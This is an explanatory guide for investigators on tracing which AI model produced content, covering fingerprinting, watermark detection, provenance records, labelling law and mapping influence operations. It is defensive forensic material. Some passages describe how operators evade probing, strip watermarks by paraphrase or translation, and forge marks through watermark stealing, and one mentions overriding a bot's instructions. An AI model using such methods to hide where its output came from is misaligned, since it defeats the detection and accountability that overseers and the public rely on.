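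The three best chatbots mistakenly attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think distillation may be the reason, since Anthropic has accused the developers of both models of training on Claude's outputs. The answer "Claude" is strong evidence that GPT did not write a text, but it barely helps distinguish Claude from these two models. Its likelihood ratio for Claude over Kimi K3 is at most about 1.1 (1 / 0.89).

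When the list of candidates may not include the true source, investigators can let the method reject every candidate. In a test by Ko and colleagues, a text counted as unmatched if none of the three adapted models explained it better than the original, unadapted one. The method rejected 68% of the texts from one model and 75% from another, neither of which had a reported link to GPT, Claude or Gemini. But it rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from each of seven recent models that were also not on the list, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Rejection works best on models that write unlike any candidate, which are also the least likely to cause a mistaken attribution.

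A classifier may attribute a text to a model on its list when the true source is not on the list. An investigator can measure this error by removing one known model from the list, retraining the classifier and testing it on that model's texts. If the classifier assigns most of them to some other model with 95% confidence, then 95% confidence on the disputed text is weak evidence of its source. Repeating the test for each candidate shows which models the classifier names when the true source is missing.

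### Probing a live service

If a bot answers messages, an investigator can choose what it writes about, but asking it which model it is seldom identifies the model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that most models tested could not give their own name, and that several open-weight models named OpenAI as their developer, probably because their actual developers had trained them on OpenAI outputs. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave.

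LLMmap identifies a model from its replies to a small set of engineered queries. A good query draws different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model under different system prompts. Some queries ask about the model's training or its maker, where even false answers can be distinctive. Others request something a model should refuse, because models word their refusals differently. Still others mix several languages in one sentence. A classifier then uses all the replies together to identify the model.

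LLMmap identified the right model among 42 candidates 95.3% of the time with eight queries, and about 90% of the time with three. The test used system prompts and settings that were absent from the classifier's training data, some of which gave the model documents or told it to reason step by step. The weakest result, about 85%, was for a Llama model that the classifier confused with another company's fine-tuned version of the same model. When the researchers added a new model to the reference collection without retraining the classifier, it identified that model 81% of the time. A separate check for whether a model was missing from the collection was right about 82% of the time.

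An operator who knows the queries can interfere with them. In one experiment, software altered any reply that seemed to answer two of the most useful kinds of query, and LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. New queries of other kinds restored accuracy to a similar level.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Sometimes the question is narrower, such as whether a service that claims to run a certain Llama model really does. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The investigator sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of replies could have come from one source. The test compares replies to the same prompt, position by position, and calculates

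D = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the suspect replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, replies are about as similar between the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within the first set, 0.28 within the second and 0.20 between them. Then D is 0.30 + 0.28 − (2 × 0.20), or 0.18. To test whether chance could explain this difference, the investigator mixes all the replies, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates D. If nine of 999 random divisions give 0.18 or more, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 0.01.

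With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical altered model 77.4% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. The alterations were watermarks and several degrees of compression, which providers use to cut costs. The test detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. A harder version, which compared characters rather than tokens, always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where the rate was about three in four for some pairs. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services in 2024 and found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of the Llama models Meta had released. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to AI agents, comparing which tools they choose instead of what they write.

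The test assumes the investigator can use the same settings for the bot and the model it is compared with. A bot with a hidden system prompt will write differently from a copy of the same model without one, so a large D may reflect the prompt. A small D does not prove the models are identical, because the test may have used too few replies to detect a difference.

### Random numbers as fingerprints

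Language models are biased when asked to choose at random, and each has its own bias. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models in four languages for one-word answers, such as a random number, colour or animal. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, one Qwen model answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Bruckner then measured how much the distributions of answers differed.

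To check a claimed identity, the investigator accepts the claim if the model's distance from a trusted copy is below a cut-off. With all 40 prompts and a cut-off that made the two error rates equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight of the prompts and about 120 queries in total, the error rate was 10.6%. Even at 7.3%, about 12 of the 164 other models would pass as the claimed model, so the method is better at checking a specific claim than at finding an unknown model. When Bruckner used it to name a model's family, it was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

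In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified models with a single query asking for 294 integers between 1 and 355. Their classifier uses which numbers appear and how each relates to those before it. It picked the right model from 51 candidates 92.7% of the time with one answer and 97.1% with four. With only the first 32 integers, accuracy was 50%. The researchers did not control the system prompts or settings, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a bot instructed to adopt a persona.

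Fine-tuning and hosting can change a model's fingerprint even when no one intends to deceive. Bruckner found that, after heavy training by its developer, one model built on Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Many services also route requests among several hosting companies, which may compress the model differently. In ten of 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model, the two hosts differed more than some pairs of different models do. An investigator should record which host answered, if the service discloses it, and repeat the test on another day.

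A model's replies show only part of what distinguishes it from other models. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which methods with direct access to a model's parameters were nearly perfect at recognising copies, while methods that relied on replies were less reliable. If police seize a server that runs an open-weight model, they should examine the model file before testing its replies.

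### When an investigator can probe a suspect account

Probing works only if a model answers. Many accounts in influence operations post prepared comments and never reply, or have a person write the replies. If an account does answer automatically, eight questions may fit into an ordinary conversation, but 250 would probably exceed its limits or alert the operator. Equality testing also needs independent answers to the same prompt, which a bot that remembers the conversation does not give. The larger tests suit services that sell access to a model. Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar on each test.

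The legal risk varies by country and is lowest when the investigator has the owner's permission or pays for the service and stays within its terms. Bruckner argues that ordinary requests within a paid quota raise no consent issue. Pasquini and colleagues are more cautious. They tested only applications they controlled and call for the owner's explicit permission before anyone uses LLMmap on an application.

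A suspected influence operation will not give investigators permission to test its bots. Asking a public bot a few ordinary questions from a genuine account is usually defensible, though the platform's rules still apply. Trying to override the bot's instructions is riskier, since it may break those rules and, in some countries, computer misuse law. Getting around a login or a rate limit is riskier still. Many platforms also ban fake accounts, including those run by investigators, and police may need authorisation for undercover contact.

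Whoever sends the queries should save the complete exchange with timestamps, including failed attempts. The result applies only to the model that replied that day, which may not be the model that wrote the account's posts a month earlier.

### Images and video

Attributing an image follows the same steps as attributing a text, but the features come from the pixels. An image generator usually builds a picture from a smaller internal version, and enlarging it can leave faint, regular patterns. An analyst can isolate these patterns by subtracting a smoothed copy of the image from the original, which leaves mostly fine detail. Averaging this detail over many images from one generator cancels out their different subjects and keeps what they have in common. The analyst then compares the disputed image with each generator's average, or trains a classifier on the examples.

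Different products may share the component that leaves the pattern, so a match can point to a whole group of generators. The content may also come from a generator that isn't on the classifier's list. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), most earlier work on unknown sources dealt with GANs, an older type of generator that is usually easier to attribute than current diffusion models and commercial systems. Some methods identify only the generator's architecture, which many models can share. Others add an "unknown" category, which prevents some overconfident mistakes but does little to improve attribution when unfamiliar generators appear. The paper instead trains the classifier on unlabelled images collected from the internet, so that the training covers a wider range of sources.

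Attribution depends on fine detail even more than detection does, so a classifier trained on clean files from each generator would face the mismatch that Lin and colleagues found between laboratory images and images that had circulated online. Editing also makes attribution harder. In the case where an operator had ChatGPT modify a picture apparently made with Gemini, naming only one of the two would have been incomplete.

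Frames from one video clip share a prompt, a scene and a compression setting, so 1,000 frames contain far less evidence than 1,000 separate images. A finished video may also combine clips from several generators with a synthetic voice from another company, in which case the analyst has to attribute each part separately.

### Combining evidence across posts

A single short post says little about its source, so investigators are tempted to add up many of them. Suppose each of ten posts is four times as probable under model A as under model B. If the posts are independent under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratios multiply:

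4 × 4 × … × 4 = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

An investigator who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against model A would end with odds of about 1,049 to 1 in its favour, a probability of about 99.9%.

Now suppose the operator typed one prompt asking for ten comments in support of the energy minister. The comments share a subject, a tone and perhaps a list of talking points from the prompt. If those talking points contain words that the classifier associates with model A, it will tend to attribute all ten comments to model A for the same reason. In the extreme case, the other nine comments provide no further evidence, so the likelihood ratio is still 4 and the odds are 4 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.4%.

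In most real cases, the likelihood ratio lies between 4 and a million, and an investigator can find out roughly where by testing whole batches. They would ask each model for ten comments from a single prompt, repeat this with many prompts, and give each batch one total score. Suppose 160 of 200 batches from model A score at least as high as the disputed batch, as do 10 of 200 from model B. The likelihood ratio for the batch is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability that model A produced the batch is about 1.6%.

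If the posts clearly came from three unrelated prompts, the investigator could score them as three batches and multiply the ratios. Posts that appear within minutes of each other, or make the same points in the same order, probably belong in one batch. If the evidence is unclear, treating the posts as one batch is safer.

Even separate answers to a fixed question are not fully independent. In the integer test by Meng and colleagues, attribution from a single answer was correct 92.7% of the time. If errors were independent and equally common for every model, a simple majority vote over five answers would be correct more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 97.4%, and every remaining error confused two models from the same developer. More answers from the same source reduce random noise but do not separate two models that behave alike.

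### What a model's identity proves about its user

Suppose the newspaper proves that ChatGPT wrote the sixty accounts' comments, then learns that the ministry's public relations firm pays for ChatGPT. If half of all such firms do, this at most doubles the odds that the firm was responsible, because an innocent firm would have a 50% chance of having a subscription, while a firm that used its own subscription would certainly have one. If nine in ten firms pay for it, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.1.

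A match to a rare model would be better evidence. If only ten organisations had access to a fine-tuned model, a reliable match would narrow the field to those ten and anyone they had shared it with. But the investigator would need samples from that model to recognise it, and its owners have no reason to provide any. The modified Llama 3 models that Recorded Future linked to CopyCop are uncommon in ordinary office work, but anyone can download such models.

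Changes over time can be stronger evidence of whether accounts belong together. If all sixty accounts switched from one model to another on the same afternoon, a single operator might plausibly be running them. The investigator would first have to check whether a popular app had changed its default model that day, since thousands of unrelated users would then have switched too. Even if the accounts did share an operator, the switch wouldn't reveal who it was. To link a particular text to a particular customer, an investigator needs the developer's logs or other records that connect a person to the account.

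## Checking watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer places in generated content so that a detector can find it later. A provenance record is signed metadata about how a file was made and edited. Because a watermark detector tests for one specific signal, a positive result can be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint match. The check works only if the developer marked the content, the mark survived, and the investigator has access to a detector.

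### How a text watermark works

The green-list scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) is the easiest watermarking scheme to follow. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount δ, and the model picks from the adjusted probabilities. Because the split depends on the preceding token, the scheme doesn't favour the same tokens throughout the text.

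Raising the scores of green tokens has a large effect only when more than one token is plausible. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4 (e²). If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red token, such as the last word of a famous title, has a probability of 99.9% before the change, the green alternatives still total only 0.7% after it. Code, quotations and short factual answers therefore carry a weak watermark.

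A person who does not know the key will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector uses the key to rebuild every split, counts the green tokens, and calculates how many standard deviations the count is above the expected number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If it contains 80, z is 30 / 6.12, or 4.9. With a cut-off of 4, the theoretical false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. A 40-token post that is also 40% green has 16 green tokens instead of the expected 10, so z is only 2.2. More than 1 in 100 unmarked posts of that length would score that high.

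Pooling an account's posts makes a watermark easier to detect. Ten such posts from one account contain 160 green tokens out of 400, which gives a z of 6.9. If a person wrote half of them, the expected count falls to 130 and z to 3.5. The investigator has to choose the posts before seeing their scores and allow for the number of accounts tested. Among 100,000 innocent accounts, a z cut-off of 4 would still flag about three.

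The formula treats each token as an independent draw, but real text contains repeated pairs of tokens, and a repeated pair gets the same colour each time. Some detectors therefore count each distinct pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z-score is an approximation and produces more false positives than the theory predicts.

### SynthID and textGrain

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes how it works. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are settled at random. The detector recomputes these values for a disputed text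 and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Suppose two words are equally likely, the tournament has one round, and the key favours the first word. The two candidates are the same word half the time. Otherwise the favoured word wins, which raises its probability from 50% to 75%. After different preceding words, the key may favour the second word, so neither becomes more common over a long text.

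The watermark seems to reduce quality only slightly. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version on two open-weight models. For prose, the watermark changed perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text) by an average of −0.3%, no more than changing the random seed did. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on a Llama model and did not fall on a Gemma model.

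OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, in October 2026. It also uses a key to steer choices between acceptable tokens. A fixed budget limits how much the watermark can reduce the model's normal variety, which makes the output less repetitive. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this design also makes the watermark harder to detect.

### How often the detectors are right

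OpenAI's published figures for textGrain, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), are for a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. At the same target, Nemecek and colleagues detected open-source SynthID-Text only 39% of the time at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. The models and texts were different, so these figures do not show which scheme is better. On code, SynthID-Text detection was barely above chance. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so there was nothing in them to detect.

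If the false positive rate really is 1%, a textGrain flag on a 200-token passage has a likelihood ratio of about 80. But many schemes guarantee that rate only as an average over all the keys a developer might draw, while the developer draws one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of the possible keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a developer who drew one of the bad keys has a detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten.

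Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested 1,000 random keys for each of ten text and image watermarks, mostly on collections of 10,000 unmarked items. On the worst collection for each scheme, 14.7% of green-list keys had a false positive rate above 1.5%, as did 4.5% of keys for the researchers' reconstruction of textGrain. Some keys do badly because human texts share common phrases, so a key that happens to colour many common word pairs green raises the score of nearly everything people write.

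The SynthID detector that Google's researchers describe most fully uses a trained score with no formula for its cut-off, so the operator has to set the cut-off using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set it using ordinary web pages, the detector worked well on similar pages. On Python code, however, all 1,000 keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked files, and the average key flagged more than a third. At that average rate, a flag could at most triple the odds that a file is watermarked. Google and Anthropic have not disclosed how they calibrate their detectors, so their actual false-positive rates may be lower.

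If a scheme's false positive rate, averaged over all keys, stays within its stated limit, a much stricter cut-off keeps high false positive rates rare among individual keys. For example, if the average is at most 0.0025%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because any more would push the average over 0.0025%. With this cut-off, none of the tested keys had a rate above 1.5%. On 1,000-token texts, detection of the reconstructed textGrain stayed at 99.9%, while detection by a simpler SynthID detector fell from 97.8% to 93.4%. Detection falls further on short texts. This remedy doesn't work for the trained SynthID detector, because its error rate depends on how closely the calibration sample resembles the disputed text.

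As with other detectors, an investigator can check a watermark detector's false positive rate on matched controls. Texts from before the developer began watermarking its output can serve as controls, because any flag on them is an error.

### Marks in images and sound

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how SynthID watermarks images. A separate program, the encoder, slightly changes the finished picture, and a matching decoder looks for those changes. Because the encoder does not depend on how the picture was generated, other companies can use it too. The decoder can also return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

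Some image watermarks carry a message in bits. VideoSeal, one of the schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, reads the bits from a picture and counts how many match the expected message. Suppose the message has 32 bits and each bit read from an unrelated picture is like a fair coin toss. About 16 bits should then match, and the probability that at least 28 match is about 1 in 100,000. Real decoders can produce certain bits more often on certain kinds of picture, so this calculation also needs checking against unmarked images of the same kind.

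Checking an image for a watermark can quickly settle a narrow question. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a picture that seemed to show him between two American drug enforcement agents spread online. Reporters at Wired checked it with Gemini, which found a SynthID watermark. This was good evidence that someone had generated or edited the picture with Google's AI, but it did not show who did so or whether they meant it as a joke or propaganda.

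A mark may show that an AI tool edited a file rather than generated it. If a witness uses an AI tool to sharpen a genuine photograph of a massacre, for example, the tool may mark the result. A journalist who finds the mark should ask for the original file, because treating the mark as proof of fabrication would mean rejecting real evidence.

### Signed provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software computes a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and puts it in a record with details such as the tool used and the date. The company that provides the tool signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm the signature, then recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed.

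A valid provenance record shows whose key signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but the information in the record may still be false. In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. An investigator should check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate and whether the signer is on the verification tool's trust list.

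Provenance records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. OpenAI therefore puts both a signed record and a SynthID mark on its images. The record gives more detail, while the mark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

A provenance record can expose people who never used AI. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her distribution partners require software that supports C2PA. The software asked for her name, email and country when she installed it, so a record attached to the footage might identify her. Investigators who receive leaked files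 should keep the original private and check its metadata before they publish or share a copy.

### Who marks what, and who may check

By December 2026, the largest developers marked much of their output, but outsiders could check far less of it. The table summarises coverage and access.

| Developer | What it marks | Who may check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from all current Claude models, worldwide; signed records on supported files | Text: approved organisations. Files: anyone |
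| Google | Most text, images, audio and video, with SynthID | Text: no public check. Other media: anyone |
| OpenAI | Text for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and for API customers who switch it on; images, with signed records and SynthID; audio, with SynthID | Text: approved researchers and expert organisations. Images and audio: anyone |
| Meta | Images, with signed records and invisible marks | Invisible marks: Meta and partner platforms, as of July 2025 |

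Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that output from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. It lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers among those who can apply to use the text detector. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a mark, and the company keeps it off the public web because it may miss marks or give false positives. Vappingo, a proofreading company, notes that Google's public check covers images, video and audio but not pasted text. The entry on access to Meta's detector relies on the Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices.

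Anyone who held Anthropic's key could produce text that passes as Claude's, and anyone with unlimited use of the detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. Restricting access to the key and the detector guards against both, but it leaves the developer in control of the evidence. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a person whose writing a detector wrongly flags can challenge the result only through the company that produced it. They want detectors to report scores and be audited by independent bodies. Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public (*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

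Outsiders struggle to confirm that a service marks its text. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to detect the watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. He asked the model to complete sentences with random words and looked for preferences that depended on the preceding text. A published test found no watermark in ten configurations, although Anthropic had stated that the model was marked. Using a local model, he showed one way a test can miss a watermark. SynthID-Text leaves repeated passages unmarked, so if the software counts the prompt as earlier text, a test that has the model copy the prompt measures only unmarked words.

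A redesigned test found a strong pattern in Fable but not in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. The planned analysis was still inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions of the prompt more often than others. After Anthropic began watermarking the two Claude models, the pattern appeared in one of them, which suggests that the watermark causes it. However, a Qwen model with no watermark produced a pattern of similar size. The pattern did not appear in the other watermarked Claude model, so a null result from such a test is weak evidence that a service has no watermark.

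No shared detector exists, and each company's detector finds only that company's watermark. An investigator who suspects that a text came from one of four companies' models therefore has to apply to each company separately.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI output. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems on the market before that date had a transition period. A voluntary code of practice, with about 190 signatories, commits companies to provide detection as well as marking. In a European Commission (2026) study of text marking, reliability also includes resistance to forgery.

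The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, and Information Age notes an exception for very short text, which covers many social media posts. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Those who publish AI text have a separate duty to label it visibly. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person with legal responsibility has reviewed the text. An article that carries a hidden mark can therefore lawfully appear without a visible label.

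California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week. It requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text. From January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data in uploads and show it to users. They must also avoid knowingly stripping it, where technically feasible. Investigators should then find provenance records more often in copies taken from social media.

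Liu and colleagues list China among the jurisdictions that already require labels on AI content. Its rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require visible labels and metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata and label posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The rules also prohibit maliciously deleting or forging labels.

None of these laws makes a missing mark proof of human authorship. If a provider should have marked a text but did not, the missing mark may be evidence of a breach, but an investigator first has to prove by other means that the provider's system wrote the text.

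### Removing a mark

A text watermark survives copying and pasting because the signal is in the choice of words, but it weakens as people change those words. In OpenAI's tests, detection of textGrain fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely but a full rewrite will. Nemecek and colleagues similarly conclude from published tests of SynthID-Text and related schemes that light edits leave the mark largely intact, paraphrasing by another model greatly weakens it, and translation removes it. They also describe a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark, which received more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

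Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, describe strong watermarking as impossible against adaptive removal, in which the attacker adjusts to the scheme. The theoretical argument assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is as good as the original and can keep producing new versions of similar quality. If so, enough changes will take the text far from the marked original, and any detector that still flagged it would also flag many unmarked texts.

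Even given this result, removing a watermark might take many changes, and the attacker needs a reliable judge of quality. An influence operation with an unmarked model good enough to do all this could often use that model to write the posts instead. The result matters more where the marked model is clearly better than the alternatives, because judging or rewording a good text is easier than writing one. An investigator can therefore expect watermarks to catch mainly careless users and those with no reason to hide their use of AI.

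### Why a forged mark is worse

When an operator removes a watermark, the investigator loses one piece of evidence but can still use others. A forged watermark points the investigator to the wrong source, with what looks like mathematical proof. Someone could discredit a human writer by adding a watermark to that person's work, or embarrass a company by putting its watermark on a racist tract.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker could forge or remove green-list watermarks with an average success rate above 80%, for less than $50. The attacker learns the pattern by collecting a model's output, without needing the key. Their result does not give a success rate for Claude's or OpenAI's current scheme. SynthID-Text and textGrain base each choice on several preceding tokens instead of one. This gives an attacker more combinations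 to learn, but it also makes the mark easier to remove by editing a few words.

A watermark can mislead even when no one has forged it. Changing one word of a 200-token statement can reverse its meaning but leave nearly all the marked tokens in place. Desyatirikov also cites research showing that models can learn a watermark through distillation, so a student model trained on enough marked text might reproduce part of its teacher's mark. This is a possibility to rule out when an open-weight model writes very much like Claude.

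Suppose a detector finds 80% of marked texts and has a 1% false positive rate, and an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a text the model did not write would carry a forged or transferred mark. The likelihood ratio is then not 80 but about 13:

0.80 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 13

Even a statistical test that never produced a chance match would only raise the likelihood ratio to 16 (0.80 / 0.05). A p-value of one in a million rules out coincidence, but it doesn't measure the chance of forgery. An investigator has to estimate that separately, by asking who would gain from a forgery and whether they had the means.

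Developers can make watermarks harder to forge in a few ways. In a publicly detectable scheme, the developer embeds the mark with a private key and publishes a different key that can only verify it, so anyone can check for the mark without becoming able to forge it. Nemecek and colleagues note that such schemes exist, but none of the large developers has announced one for text. A developer can also change keys regularly, so that an attacker has less text to learn any one pattern from. Delbianco and colleagues propose signed detector reports, which would let a court confirm that a result is genuine but would not make the mark itself harder to copy.

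Giving every customer a different key would make attribution more precise, because a match would identify an account, but it would also create a surveillance tool. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, but outsiders cannot confirm how a company assigns its keys. Separate keys would also need far lower error rates. Testing one unwatermarked text against 1,000 customers' keys, each with a 1% false positive rate, would produce about ten false matches.

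### What a result can support

A valid mark is evidence that a particular system processed the content. Anthropic states that its mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. For example, a genuine supporter of the energy minister might write a comment in Kazakh and have Claude translate it into English. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the English text carries a full mark even though the opinion and the argument are the supporter's own.

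Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, warns that Claude's watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread. Anthropic replies that the watermark can attach only to words Claude chooses, and that a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect. Both can be right, because "proofreading" covers anything from fixing a typo to rewriting half the sentences. Comparing the text with the writer's original draft would show how much Claude changed, which the detector cannot do.

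A text's date can help check a watermark flag. OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text in October 2026, so a textGrain flag on a post from 2025 must be a false positive or come from a later edit or a forgery. OpenAI applies the mark only for eligible users in the EU and API customers who switch it on, so a genuine mark makes those accounts more likely sources than others, but it does not identify a specific account.

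Failing to find a mark is much weaker evidence than finding one. If an investigator knew that any 200-token passage from ChatGPT would have carried a mark, a negative result on a passage of that length would divide the odds that ChatGPT wrote it by about five (0.20 / 0.99). If editing had cut the detection rate to 17%, the same result would barely change the odds, multiplying them by about 0.84 (0.83 / 0.99).

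The investigator usually does not know whether the text should have had a mark. Suppose the newspaper thinks there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT wrote a 200-token article praising the minister, and that one in ten such ChatGPT articles would come from an account whose output OpenAI marks. With the same error rates, the detector would find no mark in 91% of ChatGPT's articles and 99% of human authors' articles. A negative result would therefore lower the probability that ChatGPT wrote the article only from 50% to 48%. The probability would fall even less for the accounts' 40-token comments.

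The result is even weaker evidence about whether any AI wrote the article, because the operator may have used an open-weight model. Some schemes build the watermark into a model's parameters so that users cannot simply switch it off, but users can still choose a model without one. Older unmarked models will remain available no matter how many developers adopt watermarks later.

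## Tracing an influence operation through public evidence

Detectors, fingerprints and watermarks test how a piece of content was made, while open-source investigators try to work out whether sixty accounts or seventy websites belong to one operation. They use material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, domain records and page histories. They usually collect the posts, group similar ones and look for accounts that behave alike. They then trace the websites, check whether the people supposedly involved exist, and measure how far the content spread.

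### Collecting evidence before it disappears

Platforms often delete an operation's posts once it becomes known, so investigators save copies first. In October 2026, a video on X falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting a former student. For its article *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), the fact-checking site Lead Stories saved copies of the post, its detector results and its news searches in a public web archive. X suspended the account, but the archived copies let others check the work. A good copy also records when it was made and the account's permanent ID number, because an operator can change a username.

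How an investigator finds accounts affects what those accounts seem to show. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They started with six channels and followed the links that Telegram attaches to forwarded messages. This led mostly to pro-Russian and similar channels, because the mainstream outlets among the six forwarded nothing. They then searched by keyword for channels with other points of view and added 28, which carried half of all the messages about the conflict. If they had stopped after the first step, they would have greatly overestimated the pro-Russian share of the conversation.

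### Grouping posts by wording and meaning

The simplest way to find copied posts is to compare their words. The Jaccard score divides what two sets share by everything they contain:

J(A, B) = (number of items in both sets) / (number of items in either set)

Two identical comments score 1. "The minister kept our bills down" and "Thanks to her, families pay less for power" make the same point but share no words, so they score 0.

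Text embeddings can match such pairs. A language model turns each post into a long list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The investigator compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Some models can match posts across languages, which helps with cases like the one in *Deepfakes, Noise and Doubt*, a report by Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations. Tumblr accounts published AI-generated articles simultaneously in English and Tibetan before an election among Tibetan exiles. Graphika linked the accounts to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-linked operation.

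The investigator has to decide how similar two posts must be to count as a match. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, linked posts from the 2024 US election with a cosine similarity above 0.82. A standard formula gave a minimum cluster size of about 12 posts, but when they read through the results, many of the small clusters had no common story, so they raised the minimum to 60. Such choices are reasonable, but a small operation could fall below the minimum. Investigators should publish their cut-offs and show whether the finding holds with different ones.

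### Scoring the links between accounts

Similar posts may come from people who have never met, so the next step is to look for accounts that repeatedly do the same things. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the investigator connects each account to its actions, then links pairs of accounts according to how many actions they share. A shared action could be posting the same link or image, or making the same point within the same ten minutes.

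The Jaccard score works here too, with actions in place of words. Suppose one of the sixty accounts that praised the energy minister shared 12 links during the week, another shared 10, and 8 links appear on both lists. The two lists contain 14 different links, so the coordination score is

J = 8 / 14 = 0.57

Two strangers who read the same newspaper might also score 0.57. A null model estimates how often ordinary behaviour produces such scores. Analysts can build one by shuffling who shared which links, while keeping the number of links each account shared and the number of accounts that shared each link. Many accounts still share the popular links, so the shuffled data show how much overlap popularity alone would cause.

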